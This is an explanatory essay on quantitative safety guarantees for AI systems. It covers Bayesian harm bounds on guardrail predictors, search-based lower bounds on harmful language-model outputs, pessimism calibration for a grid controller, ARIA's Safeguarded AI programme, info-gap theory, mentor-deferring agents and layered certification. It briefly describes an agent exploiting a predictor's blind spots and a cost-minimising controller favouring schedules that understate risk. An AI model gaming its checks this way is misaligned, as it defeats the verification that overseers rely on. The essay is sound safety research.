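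Bengio and colleagues illustrate the first point with a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgements for each user, and that 1 in 100 predictors in a group would make any one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the 1 in 100 illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the tiny share depends almost entirely on it. If 1 in 100 predictors underestimates slow psychological harm in general, that one flaw could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share would be 1 in 100. In the appendix, they accept that dangerous predictors may stop being rare if the errors that matter lie in directions that training hardly penalises.

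The theorem measures danger by the ideal Bayesian posterior, so even if both quantities are small, it does not show that the predictor's estimates are conservative about the world. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, an honest predictor could rate a deadly plan as safe and the theorem would still hold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. They also have to assume that the guardrail would be adequate over a whole period of use if the predictor matched the ideal posterior exactly, because many small permitted increases in risk could add up.

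The argument that the predictor approaches this posterior holds only in the limit of enough computing power. With less, the predictor may be overconfident on some rare questions. These errors might hardly matter in ordinary use, but an agent looking for loopholes would seek them out.

The case also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile queries or the safety of larger agents built around the predictor. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

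Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

### Lower bounds on harm

For language models, researchers can carry out this kind of refutation without any statistical doubt. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful answers to a given prompt and add up their probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer, because any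 harmful answers that the search missed could only add to it. They use patterns in the model's activations to guide the search. If the patterns are a poor guide, the bound will be low but still correct.

In one experiment, a small Llama model was asked for the best ways to rob a bank. At one setting, a search through the tree of possible responses proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 1.34 × 10⁻⁶. Ordinary sampling with the same computing budget, enough for about 35 answers, found no harmful ones and gave an upper limit of 10%. The lower bound would have disproved a developer's claim that the probability was below 10⁻⁷, but not a claim of 10⁻⁵, although the true probability could have been a thousand times higher than that. A longer search can raise the lower bound, but a useful upper bound would require covering almost all of the probability in a tree far too large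 to explore.

The lower bound also depends on what counts as harm. In another experiment, any answer that named one of three software tools counted as harmful, even if it first warned the user that hacking is illegal. A critic could reasonably dispute that label while accepting the mathematics.

The method would apply to only part of a verifier's task because it relies on exact probabilities, which are available for a language model's outputs but not for events in the world. A developer could use it to prove that an agent has at least a one-in-a-million chance of proposing a particular switching plan. If engineers can calculate that the plan would burn out a line, and the verifier approves it, then any claim that the whole system's risk is below one in a million is false. If the search finds no such plan, the claim remains unproven.

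## Where could calibration work, and what could set pessimism elsewhere?

A committee can check a pessimism setting against outcomes when failures are frequent and minor, and it could calibrate one under much the same conditions. The domain has to be narrow enough for the world model to cover what matters, and there must be records of how far off the model's predictions have been. The system's uses need to be numerous and similar, so that experience with some applies to the rest. Each failure must do little enough harm that people can tolerate a few. The system should also have little to gain from the model's errors, or it will steer towards cases that look rare in the records.

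Few AI systems meet all of these conditions. A controller that balances an electricity grid comes closer than most, at least for part of its job.

### Calibrating a grid controller

Suppose an AI controller schedules power stations for each half-hour of the day. It keeps some generating capacity in reserve in case demand is higher or the wind weaker than forecast. The size of the reserve is a pessimism setting. If the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 300 megawatts for demand and 400 for wind, the combined standard deviation is 500 megawatts.

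If the committee accepts a shortfall in one half-hour out of 1,000, the target β is 3.09 and the reserve is 3.09 × 500, or 1,545 megawatts. The sensitivity factors are 0.6 for demand and 0.8 for wind, so 556 megawatts of the reserve cover demand and 989 cover wind. The committee could calculate separate reserves for calm and windy days, much as a code gives different factors for different loads.

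The operator could also check the result. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so ten years of records should contain about 175 shortfalls. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%, though the estimate is less precise if one storm causes several shortfalls in a row. The harm from a shortfall is limited as long as the operator can call on emergency supplies or briefly disconnect customers who have agreed to it.

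The records contain too few shortfalls to calibrate a much stricter target. To allow only one shortfall in ten years, the committee would need a β of about 4.39 and a reserve of about 2,195 megawatts. Ten years of records would contain about one such event, so the size of the reserve would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the tail.

The incentive condition needs some care because reserve costs money, so a controller that minimises cost will favour schedules for which the model understates the reserve needed, such as those that rely on a wind farm with overly optimistic forecasts. The operator could have a separate program set the reserve. The operator could also measure shortfalls under the AI controller's own schedules instead of using records from human schedulers, and keep extra reserve on standby during the trial.

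Other settings in the same controller differ widely in how much evidence they could draw on.

| Pessimism setting | Available evidence | Could a committee calibrate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve for forecast errors | Thousands of half-hours a year | Yes, for shortfalls that occur several times a year |
| Margin on line temperature | Sensors on the lines | Yes, within the range of weather and current measured |
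| Threshold for switching to a backup controller | Logs of normal operation | For false alarms, but not for missed dangers |
| Limit on the chance of a national blackout | Very few comparable events | No |
| Cutoff α for effects missing from the model | None | No |
| Allowance for a deliberate attack | Past attacks, which attackers learn from | No |

The operator can therefore calibrate the reserve well and still know little about the risk of a national blackout. To guard against one, it would have to rely on protection that works whatever the controller does, such as cut-outs that keep one bad plan from bringing down the whole grid.

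### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Grid balancing is also an example application in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), an April call for proposals, describes the original plan. Experts, helped by AI assistants, would write a world model and a safety specification for one domain, such as energy, transport, telecommunications, healthcare or supply chains. A more powerful AI system, securely confined, would then produce a controller for the domain and a proof that the controller was safe.

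Because the world model would be uncertain, the verifier might estimate a bound on the probability that a plan violates the specification, and reject the plan if the estimate exceeded C, the threshold in the harm bound. If verification failed, control would pass to a backup policy that performed less well but was safe in a wider range of situations. ARIA assigned the question of acceptable risk to a separate part of the programme, which would develop ways for the people affected to deliberate about it together.

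ARIA planned to narrow the applications to between two and four areas in July 2026 and to have deployable products or real pilots by the end of 2027. Those pilots could have supplied the operating records that calibration needs.

The plan changed later in 2025, when ARIA stopped the selection process for an £18 million machine-learning award. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director and the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, explained the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so the abilities the award was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA decided to broaden its toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof instead. It later dropped a planned call for applications that control physical systems, and it now backs eight cybersecurity projects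 with £22 million, according to the programme's current web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, the new director, Nora Ammann, gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than expected, and a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such verifiers had become less likely. Neither reason concerns calibration, so the change is not evidence that ARIA tried to calibrate pessimism and failed.

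It does mean that evidence from physical systems will probably come more slowly. Calibration is also less useful in cybersecurity, where attackers choose the inputs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. If a proof covers every message an attacker could send, nobody has to estimate how often attackers send each one. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

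Ammann still lists grid balancing among the applications that could follow. One design in the thesis combines a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, which are certified as a single system. The modelling framework is also meant to represent both Bayesian probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that can't be given a probability. A committee that uses Knightian uncertainty needs another way to decide how wide a range of possibilities to consider.

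### Why engineers keep safety factors

Structural engineers have long faced this difficulty. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that engineers need both safety factors and probabilistic risk assessment. Probabilistic assessment helps them set priorities and judge how effective safety measures are. But in most applications, uncertainties keep it from giving an objective probability of failure, and engineers still need safety factors for dangers that have no meaningful probability.

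*Safe Design*, an earlier paper (Hansson, 2006), gives the reasons more fully. It lists five things that safety factors are meant to cover: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, imperfect theories of how a structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probability distributions, at least away from the tails. The other three concern mistakes in the theory or in its use, and a calculation can hardly include an accurate correction for the chance that it is itself wrong.

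People's reactions to a new design are also hard to predict. Hansson cites research showing that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later. Operators who trust an AI verifier might likewise review its decisions less carefully, and testing the verifier alone would not reveal this.

Hansson's clearest example is a supposedly unsinkable ship. A risk analysis finds that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for every life they are expected to save, so the money would do far more good elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should keep the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and a mistake could be disastrous.

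The example is better support for having a second barrier than for any particular safety factor. Lifeboats help whatever sinks the ship, but a factor of 2 on a beam's strength helps only with errors that act like a heavier load or a weaker beam, so it would not have stopped the wind-driven vibration at Tacoma Narrows. Structural practice reflects this. Vrouwenvelder notes that engineers still use robustness design and quality assurance, even though reliability theory should in principle cover every uncertainty.

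Hansson's argument also doesn't determine how large a safety factor should be. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) concludes that safety factor rules are methods for making decisions rather than criteria for what makes a decision right. An engineer who applies a factor of 2 to a beam has followed a sensible procedure, but the beam may still be unsafe.

### A fixed margin for AI

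A committee could adopt a fixed margin without deriving it from a failure probability. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) includes such a margin in its catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI. A developer would show that the current model is an acceptable "margin of safety" away from a plausible version with dangerous abilities. Testers would track the gap using components of the dangerous activity, or stand-in tasks, at several levels of difficulty. The catalogue mentions safety factors of 4 or more for fasteners on critical structures but gives no number for AI.

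Convention and judgement would therefore set the number, and the evidence would come from capability tests. It is hard to decide what to multiply, because AI abilities have no natural scale. Four times the load on a bolt is the same load in newtons or in pounds. But suppose that a model can complete certain tasks that take an expert two hours, and that testers think it would become dangerous at eight hours. Measured in hours, the margin is a factor of 4. On the same test, the current model might complete 60% of the tasks and the dangerous one 75%, which is a factor of only 1.25.

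A margin on a growing ability also runs out. If the length of task that new models can complete doubles every four months, a margin of a factor of 4 lasts eight months. Better tools and prompts can use up part of it without new training, which is why Gipiškis and colleagues include dangers that arise from the software built around a model.

A safety margin predictably makes a system less useful. A developer who applies a factor of 4 has to stop at a quarter of the level thought to be dangerous, even if better tests have since shown that level to be accurate. Gipiškis and colleagues mention ways engineers reduce this loss where a large margin is impractical, such as more frequent inspections, extra process controls and conservative assumptions about the worst conditions. For AI, the equivalent of more frequent inspections would be repeating the tests more often, including after release.

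A fixed margin need not be permanent. In nuclear safety, analysts used conservative methods to model accidents in the 1980s and 1990s. They later began using best estimates with stated uncertainties, a change the European Commission's Joint Research Centre attributes to large international experiments, extensive checking of the computer programs and cheaper computing. Even with that knowledge, regulators haven't settled how to use probability targets. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Probabilistic safety goals for nuclear power plants* (2011) says that how to define and apply them is far from self-evident, though it finds them valuable for interpreting the results of an analysis.

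### The largest error a plan tolerates

Instead of choosing a margin in advance, an analyst can work out how much error each plan could withstand. Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is built on this idea. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, contrasts it with worst-case analysis, which requires the analyst to say how bad things could get. When nobody can put a limit on a model's error, info-gap theory instead asks how wrong the model could be with the outcome still guaranteed to be acceptable. In symbols, the robustness of a plan is

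h* = the largest h for which every error up to size h leaves the outcome acceptable

Consider two plans for the grid. If demand exceeds the forecast by h per cent, the hottest line should reach (50 + 4h)°C under plan A and (60 + h)°C under plan B.

| Temperature limit | Error that plan A tolerates | Error that plan B tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 62°C | 3% | 2% |
| 80°C | 7.5% | 20% |

The better plan depends on the operator's temperature limit. Plan A is more robust when the limit is 62°C, but plan B is more robust when it is 80°C, even though A has the lower predicted temperature. Ben-Haim calls this preference reversal and recommends choosing the plan that meets the critical requirement most robustly over the one with the best predicted result.

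If the method were applied to the Bayesian verifier, the analyst would look for the α at which the verdict changes instead of choosing α in advance. In the earlier example with four theories, an action passes a 5% harm threshold for any α above about 0.082 and fails at lower, more pessimistic values. The analyst would report 0.082 and prefer actions that still pass at much lower values.

This needs little evidence beyond a model and a definition of an acceptable outcome. Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. In the grid example with a limit of 80°C, plan B must be more likely to succeed, because the same forecast error affects both plans and B can withstand everything that A can. But suppose the plans depended on different forecasts. If wind forecasts are usually much worse than demand forecasts, a plan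 that tolerates a 20% error in wind could be riskier than one that tolerates a 7.5% error in demand.

The main criticism of Ben-Haim's robustness measure is that it is inherently local, because it starts at the analyst's best estimate and moves outward only until the plan fails. Moshe Sniedovich makes this argument in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, where he also argues that the measure is a simple case of worst-case analysis. In *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory*, he adds that such a measure suits small errors in a good estimate, but Ben-Haim recommends it for cases where the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast. For example, a plan that tolerates a 20% error may be hopeless if the error could be 500%.

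Ben-Haim replies that a plan with large robustness deserves confidence over a wide range, so using a model as the starting point doesn't make the theory local. The analyst has to judge whether the robustness is large enough. This only partly answers the charge, because judging whether 20% is large requires some idea of how big the errors usually are, and under severe uncertainty the analyst doesn't have that information. The size of an error also depends on how the analyst measures it, as Sprenger argues in a passage quoted by Sniedovich (2011) in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*. A percentage is a natural measure of error for demand in megawatts, but there is no obvious unit for how wrong a model is about what people will do.

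The theory is most useful for comparing plans subject to the same error. When it leads the operator to reject a plan with a better predicted outcome, the operator can see what they would give up before choosing.

### Deferring to a mentor

An agent's caution could also come from a mentor the developers already trust. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with such a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and takes the most probable ones until they cover a fixed share b of the total. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models. (Cohen and Hutter write β for b, but it is unrelated to the reliability index.) The agent lets the mentor act if the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, or if every option has a worst-case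 value of zero.

The agent can avoid a catastrophe that nobody has defined for it. For any event E that has never happened, consider a copy of the true world model in which reward drops to zero forever once E occurs. Until then the copy and the true model make identical predictions, so no data can count against one without counting equally against the other. If b is high enough to include the copy, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will then choose something else or call the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

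1 − (1 − b) / (c_E w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c_E is the copy's prior probability divided by w. The result holds for events that the agent's models can represent within their computing limits.

Suppose w is one in a million and c_E is one in a thousand. To keep the chance of causing E below 10⁻⁵, the designer needs 1 − b to be at most 10⁻¹⁴. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone at first, so that the agent starts with a much higher probability on the true model. If that raised w to one half, 1 − b could be as large as 5 × 10⁻⁹. But c_E would stay the same however long the mentor acted, because the mentor never causes E and so produces no data that distinguishes the copy from the true model. Since c_E can't be measured by watching the mentor, it is as much a convention as the prior in the Bayesian harm bound.

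The guarantee assumes that the true model is among the agent's candidates and that the mentor does not cause the catastrophe. Asking a mentor to act is safer in one respect than asking one to supervise because, as Cohen and Hutter note, people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never carry out themselves.

Pessimism makes an agent reluctant to do anything new. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. They also expect it to outperform the mentor in practice, since a 99% pessimistic agent can exploit patterns that it is more than 99% sure of, and people overlook many of these. However, the safety calculation above needs 99.9999995% pessimism. For patterns that data can test, this requires only modestly more evidence. If each observation is twice as likely under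 the pattern as under its rival, an agent that starts with even odds needs 28 observations instead of the 7 needed at 99%. For an action that nobody has ever tried, past observations may not be enough, however many there are. A grid controller might therefore not use a new kind of battery until a human operator had shown it how.

Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for a powerful agent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simpler rule, in which the agent acts alone when its situation is within a certain distance of one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. That distance sets the agent's pessimism. The agent is meant to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does, with the gap shrinking towards zero over longer runs. It never observes the true probability of a catastrophe, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.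 A committee could choose the distance based on how many questions the mentor has time to answer, but that would be a target for the mentor's workload rather than for safety.

### Certifying layers separately

A developer can also divide the safety claim among several checks and set a target for each. Bensalem and colleagues propose three for an agent built on a language model. Before the agent observes its surroundings, a user layer checks that the plan matches the instructions, rules and ethical limits. An operational layer then checks that conditions are within the certified domain. During execution, a functional layer keeps physical quantities such as speed and force within bounds. If the layers succeed with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, the probability that the whole system is safe is at least

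p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If each layer's guarantee is 99.9%, the combined guarantee is 99.7%. Each layer checks something different, so all three have to succeed, unlike two monitors watching for the same danger, where one can catch what the other misses. A very reliable functional layer can't make up for a plan that misread the instructions.

The formula holds whether or not the layers fail independently. If one flaw in a shared language model made all three fail on the same occasions, the true figure would be 99.9%, and the guarantee of 99.7% would be valid but too cautious. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using separate models where possible, and basing the functional layer on a physics model that shares nothing with the language model.

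Of the alternatives, this is the most similar to calibration because its numbers come from dividing an overall target among the layers, and it needs similar evidence. For a total failure probability of 10⁻⁵, each layer could be allowed about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, and supporting that with failure-free trials alone would take about 900,000 trials per layer. Bensalem and colleagues warn that the steps of an agent's run depend on one another, so the usual statistics for independent trials don't apply. Developers would also have to re-estimate the probabilities whenever they changed the language model.

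Separating the layers still shows where calibration is possible. On the grid, engineers could use sensor records to calibrate the functional layer's limits on line temperature. They have no comparable records of whether a language model has understood an unusual instruction, so they could use a mentor or a fixed rule to set the pessimism there.

Besides rejecting some plans, three checks in a row take time. Bensalem and colleagues limit their proposal to agents that plan slowly enough to wait for the checks, and acknowledge that a sufficiently cautious layer could block every action. A half-hourly schedule leaves plenty of time for all three checks, but if a power station fails without warning and the grid must respond within seconds, only the functional layer could act fast enough.
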